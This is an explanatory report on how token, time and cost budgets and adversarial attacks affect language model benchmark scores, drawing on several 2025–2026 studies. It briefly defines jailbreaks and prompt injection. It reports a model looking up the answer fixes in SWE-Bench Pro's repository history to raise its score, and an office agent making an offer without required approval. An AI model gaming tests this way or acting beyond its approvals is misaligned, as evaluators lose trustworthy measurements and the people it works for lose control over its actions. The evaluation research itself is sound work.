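# Evaluating language model robustness under resource limits and adversarial pressure

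## What does it mean to test a language model under limits and under attack?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train current models to use that ability to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. People usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test conditions. Whoever runs the test decides how much text the model may write, how long it may work, and whether the inputs are ordinary or written to make the model fail. Testing under limits and under attack means deliberately changing those conditions and recording how the score changes.

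### How a model spends tokens

Models read and write in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and averages roughly three-quarters of a word in English, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. To write, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) describes this as a chain in which every step needs the previous step's output. A provider therefore cannot produce a whole answer at once simply by adding machines, and an answer twice as long takes roughly twice as many steps.

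Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace may include plans, false starts and checks of intermediate results. According to OpenAI's developer guide, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Users of OpenAI's models do not see the trace, but it takes up room in the context window (the most text a model can handle at once), and the company bills it as output. Developers can choose an effort setting, which guides how much the model reasons, and can also set a hard cap on the total number of tokens in the trace and answer. Cutting off the output at this cap is called truncation. If it happens while the model is still reasoning, the developer pays for a response that contains no answer.

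The cost of running a model is small for one question but becomes large over many. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 150-word answer costs about 0.8 cents. Generating a 20,000-token trace before the answer raises the cost to about 81 cents.

Agents use far more tokens. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model inside a loop, where it reads the current state, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The software that runs the loop and carries out the actions is the harness. The model has no memory from one call to the next, so a simple harness sends it the entire history at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history. The model reads 1,000 tokens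 at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and a total of 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 over *n* steps. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples this total. Fifty steps come to about 1.3 million tokens and 100 steps to about 5 million, although the history is only 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps.

Harnesses can reduce this cost by replacing old history with a summary, and providers discount text that their machines have already processed. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for it instead of $8. The growth still shows up in practice. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, found that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased its tokens more than proportionally. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software faults. The agents used on average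 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task about code and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input made up most of the cost even with the discount. The cost was also hard to predict from the task, since the most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another.

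### Tokens, turns, minutes and dollars

Evaluators usually limit a run by capping its tokens, its turns (the number of times the model responds), its wall-clock time or its monetary cost. These are different quantities, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another.

Even a token budget is ambiguous until its author states which tokens count. The imaginary agent above would use up a budget of one million tokens at its 45th step if every rereading counts, but it could continue for a thousand steps or more if only newly written text counts. Turn limits have a different weakness, because one turn may hold ten tokens or ten thousand. *OfficeTown* (2026), which plots agents' scores against the number of turns allowed, warns that turn counts "are not directly comparable as inference cost", where inference means running a model rather than training it.

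Wiedmann and colleagues limited agents by time in their experiments, which required the agents to find and operate specialist scientific models. A single step could be a quick look at a file or retraining a whole model, so a cap on steps would have meant little. A cap on tokens would have limited only the text the agents wrote, while most of the time went to running code.

How much a model can write within a time limit also depends on the system that runs it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the trade-off that providers face between the price per token and the speed at which a model generates successive tokens. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. Fast mode therefore lets the model write up to 2.5 times as much under a ten-minute limit, but half as much under a ten-dollar limit.

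Limits set in turns do not convert neatly into tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts published limits on one scale by measuring how many tokens the team's own agents had used when each limit would have stopped them. For SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, published caps range from 50 to 250 turns, which corresponded to 473,000 to 16 million tokens. The fivefold range in turns became a more than thirtyfold range in tokens, while about twenty-fivefold would be expected from rereading alone.

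Published sources often report no limit that could be converted to another unit. Of the 61 that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no turn cap. Cost caps were as rare as turn caps. Some evaluators avoid choosing a single unit by setting several limits together. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) combines limits on context, turns, tool calls, output tokens and time into one "execution budget". The tighter version allows 24 turns and a context of 16,384 tokens, and the looser one allows 250 turns and 65,536 tokens. A run ends at whichever limit it reaches first, so readers need to know which limit that was.

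### Accidents and opponents

A lot of bad input is accidental. Users mistype, scanners garble pages, and email threads include irrelevant paragraphs. To test how well a model handles such input, an evaluator can alter many inputs at random and average the results, which gives a fair estimate of the performance ordinary users will see.

Random disturbances test how a model typically behaves, but an attacker searches for the worst case, which makes the average failure rate nearly useless. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the harmless-looking ways to phrase a request. An ordinary user hits a failure one time in a hundred. Someone who tries 100 phrasings, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. With 500 tries, the probability is above 99%. These figures assume the attacker guesses blindly. A serious attacker makes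 the attack adaptive, learning from each failed attempt and adjusting the next one to the particular defence.

An attack success rate, the share of attempts or attacked tasks on which the attacker gets the intended result, is therefore meaningful only if we also know how much effort the attacker made.

Attackers have different goals. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its rules forbid, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, a third party targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page, file or email. When the model reads the text for the user, it may follow those instructions and abandon its task. Other attackers change a few letters or words in a question, or add a distracting sentence, so that the model gets wrong what it would otherwise get right.

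Some attacks also use inputs designed to waste computation. They raise costs or cause delays by leading a model to produce a needlessly long trace or an agent to take unnecessary steps. The final answer may still be correct, so a test that measures only accuracy will miss the attack. But if the model has a token cap, the attack also lowers accuracy, because the model runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. This is the clearest reason to study limits and attacks together.

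### Whose budget?

The word "budget" covers three separate things in this subject, and much confusion comes from running them together.

- **The model's budget** is what the model may spend on a task, in any of the units above.
- **The attacker's budget** is what the opponent may spend: attempts, computing power, hours of skilled work. Access belongs here too. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, separate attackers who can inspect a model's internals from those who can only send inputs and read outputs. How to put such different efforts on one scale is a problem in its own right.
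- **The evaluator's budget** is what the people running the test can afford, and it has to pay for the model's tokens and for the simulated attacker.

The evaluator's budget gets the least attention, but it limits the other two. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task, using 12.2 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees to commercial providers and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the openly available models. It still left out deliberate attacks, because finding the worst case takes many queries that adapt to the model, which Liang and colleagues judged "not feasible in this evaluation".

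Repeating runs also costs money. When Wiedmann and colleagues reran identical agents on identical tasks, they found that in 42% of configurations the agent finished on some runs but not others. They concluded that a reliable comparison needs about five runs of each configuration. If an evaluator can afford only one run, or stops attacking after twenty attempts, the result may reflect the evaluator's budget more than the model's robustness.

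### Peak accuracy, robustness and resilience

Peak accuracy is the score a model reaches with a generous budget and ordinary inputs. Companies tend to publish this score. For example, the comparison table on Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists each model's score at its highest available effort unless otherwise noted.

Robustness is a model's general ability to keep performing well when conditions get worse. Kumar and Mishra complain that the field has no agreed definition, and their own covers accuracy, safety and fairness under anything from typing errors to deliberate manipulation. This report uses resilience more narrowly, to mean how much of its unstressed performance a model keeps under a stated stress. There are several formulas for resilience, but the basic idea is to compare a model's scores with and without the stress.

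Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, attempt 100 tasks that involve reading web pages. A reasons at length and B reasons briefly. An attacker hides instructions in the pages, and a task counts as solved only if the model completes it without being diverted on any attempt.

| Conditions | Tasks A solves | Tasks B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens per task, no attacker | 90 | 78 |
| 8,000 tokens per task, no attacker | 40 | 70 |
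| 50,000 tokens, attacker with 1 attempt per task | 82 | 75 |
| 50,000 tokens, attacker with 50 attempts per task | 36 | 62 |

Model A has higher peak accuracy than Model B and would rank above it on an ordinary leaderboard. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, half the tasks are too long for A, so B wins easily. A keeps 44% of its unstressed score, while B keeps 90%. A still leads after an attacker makes one attempt, but B is well ahead after fifty, so which model is better under attack depends on the attacker's budget.

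High resilience alone is not a reason to choose a model, either. A third model that solved 20 tasks in every row would have kept 100% of its performance, but it would have been the worst choice in all four rows.

### Where the ideas come from

The study of limits is older than language models. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot that must identify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. More analysis makes a correct identification more likely, but a correct answer that comes too late is useless. They used the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that can be stopped at any moment, always return some answer, and give better answers with more time. A reasoning model does not meet the second condition if it is stopped before it has written an answer.

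Research on adversarial attacks grew largely out of image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify a picture. Researchers in that field went on to report robust accuracy, the share of images a system still gets right under the worst alteration within a set size. In 2022, HELM applied a mild version of this measure to language models, scoring each model by its worst result over a fixed list of harmless changes such as misspellings and altered capitals. More accurate models were mostly more robust, with some exceptions. On a set of questions about stories, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6% to 38.9%, even though no attacker had chosen the changes.

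## How much does a benchmark score depend on the budget it was measured with?

How much a score depends on the budget varies widely between benchmarks. On some, models gain almost nothing beyond the usual budget. On others, a larger budget raises the average score by more than ten percentage points, and some hacking tasks remain unsolved until the model has used tens of millions of tokens. A very small budget can also change which model ranks first.

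### Beyond the usual budget

The widest controlled comparison so far is the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, the source of the token conversions in the previous section. Its main experiment tested six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), the hard version of HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The study also included existing results from two hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which brought the number of models to 12. The first test is a set of 71 exercises in which the model must exploit a software weakness to find hidden text. The second, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

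Budgets, which counted input, reasoning and output tokens, ranged from 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. To fit such runs into the models' context windows, the harness used context compaction. In the main experiment, it summarised earlier turns whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens.

In the main experiment, models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. A separate model stopped runs that had started to repeat the same answer. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition.

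McFadyen and colleagues report the results as a cumulative success curve. For run *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the best score of any answer in the run, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise. Let *κ<sub>i</sub>* be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run then contributes

*S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = *s<sub>i</sub>* if *κ<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

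and the curve is the average of *S<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) over all runs. Its height at one million tokens is the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by that point. One long run therefore supplies a result for every smaller budget as well.

The table below gives the average gain when the budget rises from the largest typical published budget to the one in the study, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, which makes the rows easier to compare.

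| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

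TerminalBench shows only a small gain, but its budget grew by just 37%, starting from the most generous published limit. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on which budget counts as typical.

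The two largest gains are the least certain because their spreads are almost as large as their averages, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. The published limit for Humanity's Last Exam counts only output tokens, while the study counts all tokens, so the starting score in the table is probably a little too low and the gain a little too large. HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with all six models levelling off within 16,000 tokens.

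Scores on hacking tasks depend more strongly on the budget. On AISI's 71 exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate.

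A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, using its own hacking exercises and a set of software tasks. Token use grew roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation. The hacking exercise The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

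The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Evaluators often summarise a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. For the strongest models in AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at 80% success from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Testing only at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated both the current level and the speed of progress.

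Newer models gain more from large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the models' progress into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks. Reliability is the share of its runs on those tasks that succeed.

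Reach grew on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated increase for a task of average difficulty was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the hacking exercises, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the hacking exercises and about four-fifths as many on SWE-Bench Pro, but token use didn't clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

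Most of the progress in newer models consists of solving harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so a small budget hides it. A small budget is much better at showing whether a newer model can do the same work with fewer tokens. Average scores also hide losses. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Credit for any correct answer

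The cumulative curve overstates the models' performance. Suppose a model without feedback submits ten different answers to a question and only the fourth is right. The curve counts the question as solved from the fourth answer onwards, even though the model abandoned that answer and a user couldn't have known it was the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates didn't change on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had it.

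Much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from repeated guesses. From the first submission to the best result, scores rose by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it was not. Published evaluations that state a limit on submissions nearly always allow only one. Feedback on correctness amounts to access to the answer key on an exam question, though it is realistic for a programmer who can run tests or a mathematician with a proof checker.

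The same objection applies to separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed total budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but it added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Someone still has to recognise which of the ten answers is correct. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the gain on some benchmarks.

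Any credit a run receives is permanent, so the cumulative curve can only rise or stay flat. Testing whether a longer run makes the final answer worse therefore requires a different kind of experiment.

### Small budgets change the ranking

*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) covers the opposite end of the budget scale. The study ran four openly available models on 2,017 questions from three benchmarks, with seven output caps that doubled from 64 to 4,096 tokens, a total of 56,476 runs. A response counted as wrong if the cap cut it off before the final answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

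| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.7% | 79.2% | 91.5% |

Llama 3.3 70B dropped from first place to third, while Qwen-3 32B rose from last to second. The leader also changed with the budget on the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), but the final lead was not statistically significant on either.

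Much of this comes from truncation. At 256 tokens, Qwen-3 rarely gets past its reasoning trace, while Llama 3.3 70B writes less and finishes sooner. Guedes de Souza and Panisson repeated the comparison on only the questions that all four models had completed, to separate the ability to solve a problem from the ability to finish in time. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS still beat Qwen-3 on GSM8K, by 95.9% to 93.2%. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS led on the full set with 71.0%, but Qwen-3 led on the questions all four had completed, with 86.7%.

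The simplest explanation for Llama 3.3 70B's lead over GPT-OSS at 256 tokens is that Llama writes shorter answers. These checks do not show that it reasons better at that budget. Llama is still the better choice for someone limited to 256 tokens per answer.

Some rankings at the smallest budgets mean little in practice, though. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, came first at 512 tokens with 21.2%. The questions have four options, so random guessing would have scored about 25%.

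The details of this study apply poorly to the strongest current models. It tested models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and its largest output cap was 4,096 tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also left out several dedicated reasoning models because an output cap may not limit their hidden reasoning.

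The general pattern seems to hold for larger models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took complete outputs from six such models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and rescored each output as if it had been cut off at limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Every score came from the same outputs, so chance differences between runs could not affect the result. Accuracy fell at markedly different rates across the models. How well a model kept its accuracy depended more on how few tokens it used without a limit than on how accurate it was without one.

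A token cap stops affecting a model's score once it exceeds the length the model needs. *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, raised the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four families of models. At the medium setting, the models had used 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed. Agents can also leave time unused. Joel Becker notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours to train a small model, but agents such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after two to four hours on average. Raising the time limit doesn't help such an agent unless something also makes it keep working. Evaluators therefore need to report the tokens and time a model used as well as the cap.

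For many recent models, the effort setting matters more than the cap. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compared models at low and high effort. The models that gained most improved by about 0.6 to 0.9 logits, a unit that measures ability through the odds of a correct answer. In the simplest version of that scale, a gain of this size raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 65% to 71%. The gain is comparable to the difference between two frontier models, so a ranking that compares one model at high effort with another at low effort may mostly reflect the settings.

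### Does more reasoning ever lower the score?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models answered some questions correctly under one cap and wrongly under a larger one. The share of such questions ranged from 3.6% for GPT-OSS on GSM8K to 25.8% for Llama 3 8B on GPQA-Diamond. Excluding truncated responses lowered Llama's share to 19.1% and Qwen-3's share on GSM8K from 11.7% to 3.3%. In 1,193 pairs of runs, a model finished its answer both times but was right under the smaller cap and wrong under the larger one. The researchers attribute these losses to "overthinking", in which extra reasoning leads the model away from a correct answer.

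The experiment does not support that explanation. The prompts never mention the cap, so a model that finished within 512 tokens had no information about whether its limit was 512 or 4,096. The study also turned off random sampling, so the model should have written the same answer under both caps. Any difference between the answers must have another cause, such as small numerical differences between runs or between the providers serving the model. Llama 3 8B, which the study ran through three providers, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs. Llama 3.3 70B, which had a single provider, still accounts for 297, so the mix of providers cannot explain all the pairs. The figures are better evidence that answers vary between runs than that a larger budget does harm.

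A similar comparison in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a higher token cap almost never made a correct answer wrong. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answer wrong. In a second test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong.

Unlike a cap, an effort setting changes how the model works, so a higher setting could plausibly hurt performance. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight recent models at several settings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at the next setting up, losing eight tasks and gaining five. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per setting, and a follow-up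 with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would predict.

Smaller studies of agents show the same irregular pattern. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. That is close to what one would expect if effort made no difference, though the models date from 2025. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort on ten legal tasks but got worse at the top setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at either low or high. At the highest setting, accuracy on a few tasks fell to less than half its medium-effort level because the extra work reinforced a wrong approach. Ten tasks are too few to tell how common this is.

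Two other studies give better evidence of real harm. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured accuracy at successive points along the reasoning traces of six models. Average accuracy at the end of the trace was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its highest measured value, depending on the model. Noise may explain part of that gap, since the highest of many noisy measurements will usually be higher than the last one even if accuracy is flat. But the study found that changes for the worse became more common relative to changes for the better as traces went on, which a fixed amount of noise would not explain.

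*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) built tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. It found declines on some combinations of task and model, counting a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the margins of error did not overlap. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate as they reasoned longer. Longer reasoning can therefore cause errors that ordinary benchmarks are poor at revealing. There is much less evidence that this happens often on the tasks people usually give these models.

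A larger budget can also raise a score without better problem-solving, because it gives the model more opportunity to find flaws in the test. SWE-Bench Pro's original files include the project's history, which can contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort they tested. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at the highest effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%.

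### The same score can be too low and too high

A hacking score measured at 2 million tokens may be too low for a security agency, which needs to know what a determined, well-funded attacker could get out of the model, and too high for a company that wants to run the model cheaply on a smaller budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous ability. An attacker chooses the budget and may need only one success. Attackers can usually tell whether a hacking attempt has worked, so counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is a reasonable way to measure the danger.

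The case for testing dangerous abilities with very large budgets gets stronger as prices fall, because an attempt that few people can afford today may be cheap within a model's lifetime. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run already cost only about $10. If scores are still rising with budget, a low score cannot show that an ability is absent. AISI treats such a score as a lower bound and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra compute no longer lets the model solve new tasks.

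There are practical objections to testing at very large budgets. If success keeps rising with every doubling, no budget is large enough to give a final score, and the evaluator has to decide how well-resourced an attacker to consider. A result at a huge budget also gives little indication of how many people could repeat it. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at small budgets matter for safety too, because they show what people with few resources could do.

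For ordinary use, the score should come from the conditions the customer will have. A business usually pays for one attempt and acts on the final answer. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 100 simulated days of office work, in which other language models played the agent's colleagues. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, at its highest effort, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. On average, it completed 68.2% in a single run. An employer who saw only the first figure would overestimate how often a single attempt succeeds. In one failed run, the agent offered an advertiser a replacement slot without the required approval, and the advertiser received the offer before the agent could correct itself.

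In Barres and colleagues' tests, higher reasoning effort reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. A large budget may therefore improve an agent's measured ability much more than its restraint.

The highest effort setting can also waste money. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. On easy command-line tasks, one model took about four times as many steps without reasoning as it did at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. A strategy of starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a failed check succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting. This strategy needs a reliable way to check answers, which is often unavailable outside software and mathematics.

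A small budget can also help a test distinguish between models by keeping some tasks difficult. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites an AISI test in which removing a cap of 2.5 million tokens raised success rates so much that the time horizon could no longer be calculated. The cap had, however, understated what the models could do.

### Scores as curves

Since different readers need results at different budgets, many researchers want evaluators to publish a curve of score against budget. Noam Brown, known for building poker programs, is a prominent advocate. According to slides from a 2026 lecture in Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, the idea comes from poker research. Laboratories used to compete by building larger and larger programs, and one from Brown's group lost to four leading professionals in 2015. The slides then discuss the value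 of computing more during play in poker and Go.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety, and he proposes plotting performance against the compute used. He also wants companies to revise their preparedness frameworks (their policies for testing for dangerous abilities and responding to them) to account for realistic high-compute use.

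A full curve is awkward to put in a headline or a rule, so people will still want to reduce it to a single number. METR reviewed the main ways of doing this in a July 2026 note, which treats a score as a function of the money, tokens or time used.

| Measure | What it reports | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | What each model achieves for the same outlay | Scores are still rising at that level |
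| Score at a plateau | What a model achieves once further spending adds little | The curve never flattens |
| Expenditure at a fixed score | The least a model must spend to reach a target | The model cannot reach the target at any price |
| Returns to expenditure | How fast the score rises as spending grows | Spending and score have no steady relationship |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which an agent still matches a person with the same budget | The agent wins at every budget, or the two curves have similar slopes |

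The expenditure horizon, the newest of these, is the largest amount *x* for which *s<sub>A</sub>*(*x*) ≥ *s<sub>H</sub>*(*x*), where *s<sub>A</sub>*(*x*) and *s<sub>H</sub>*(*x*) are the agent's and the human's scores after spending *x*. METR expects agents to be ahead at low spending on most current tasks and people to overtake them as budgets grow, and the horizon marks where that happens. Once agents match or outscore people at every spending level, there is no such point, but METR suggests that the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same score would still be useful.

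Irregular, AISI's partner in the earlier hacking study, prefers to measure cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is the most economical for someone who wants the task done, but finding the most a model can do may require a much larger one.

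These measures can be no more reliable than the curve they are calculated from. To produce the curve, an evaluator can read intermediate results from a single long run, as McFadyen and colleagues did, or make separate runs with different budgets. METR warns that the two methods agree only if the agent would work the same way whatever its budget. A person with a day for a project plans differently from a person with a week, and an agent that knows its limit may also adjust its plan. METR therefore recommends telling agents their budget and how the evaluator will score them, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

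## What happens when a model's tokens or time are cut short?

The effect of a limit depends partly on how the evaluator imposes it. A model told at the start that it has 2,000 tokens can use a short method, while one that isn't told may still be reasoning when the cap ends its output. Evaluators have five main ways to impose a limit, and each tests something different.

| Type of limit | What the model knows | What the score reflects |
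|---|---|---|
| Silent truncation | Nothing | Ability, and how much the model usually writes |
| Announced budget | The limit, from the start | Ability, and skill at planning within a limit |
| Forced end to reasoning | Nothing until the cut | How good an answer the unfinished reasoning supports |
| Request to hurry | Partway through, that time is short | Whether the model can shorten its work without abandoning it |
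| Wall-clock deadline | Depends on the test | Ability, token use, and the speed of the system running the model |

A model told its budget must track how much it has written, which models do not do reliably. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models exceeded limits on their number of reasoning steps. Budget forcing avoids the problem by closing the reasoning trace at a fixed length and making the model answer.

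### Why a silent cap measures verbosity

Under silent truncation, a correct answer counts only if the model finishes it before the cap. If *L* is the length of the complete response and *B* is the cap, then

score(*B*) = Pr(*L* ≤ *B*) × Pr(correct | *L* ≤ *B*).

Under a token limit, a model's score depends on the share of its responses short enough to fit and the accuracy of those responses. Two models that would solve the same problems with unlimited tokens can therefore get very different scores.

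The supplement to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, the rescoring study from the previous section, shows how large this effect can be. Six models answered 1,288 mathematics questions from four benchmarks, ranging from MATH-500 to the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The only real run had a cap of 256,000 tokens, far more than the models normally needed, and the researchers simulated every smaller cap.

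| Model | Average tokens, unlimited | Accuracy, unlimited | 32,000 cap | 8,000 cap | 2,000 cap | 1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 38.5% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 73.8% | 31.1% | 6.9% |
| Hunyuan3 | 12,384 | 89.6% | 81.5% | 60.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 60.2% | 27.7% | 7.6% |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 89.0% | 86.1% | 49.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
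| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3% | 80.2% | 63.2% | 40.9% | 25.8% |

Without a token limit, the best and worst models score less than five percentage points apart. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash keeps 81% of its unlimited score, while Qwen-3.6-Plus keeps 42%.

Those two models fit the study's conclusion that brevity matters more than unlimited accuracy, but the other four fit it only loosely. The share of responses that fit under the cap matters more than their average length. Step-Flash writes more on average than every model except Qwen-3.6-Plus, yet it has the highest score at both 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. This is partly because long responses to hard questions pull up its overall average: it averages 4,502 tokens on MATH-500 and 31,432 on AIME. But even on MATH-500 alone, Gemini 3 Flash writes less on average than Step-Flash and scores only 16.4% at the smallest cap, compared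 with 48.6% for Step-Flash.

Low token limits also change what the test measures. At 1,000 tokens, no model solves any AIME questions, so nearly all the points models still earn come from easier problems.

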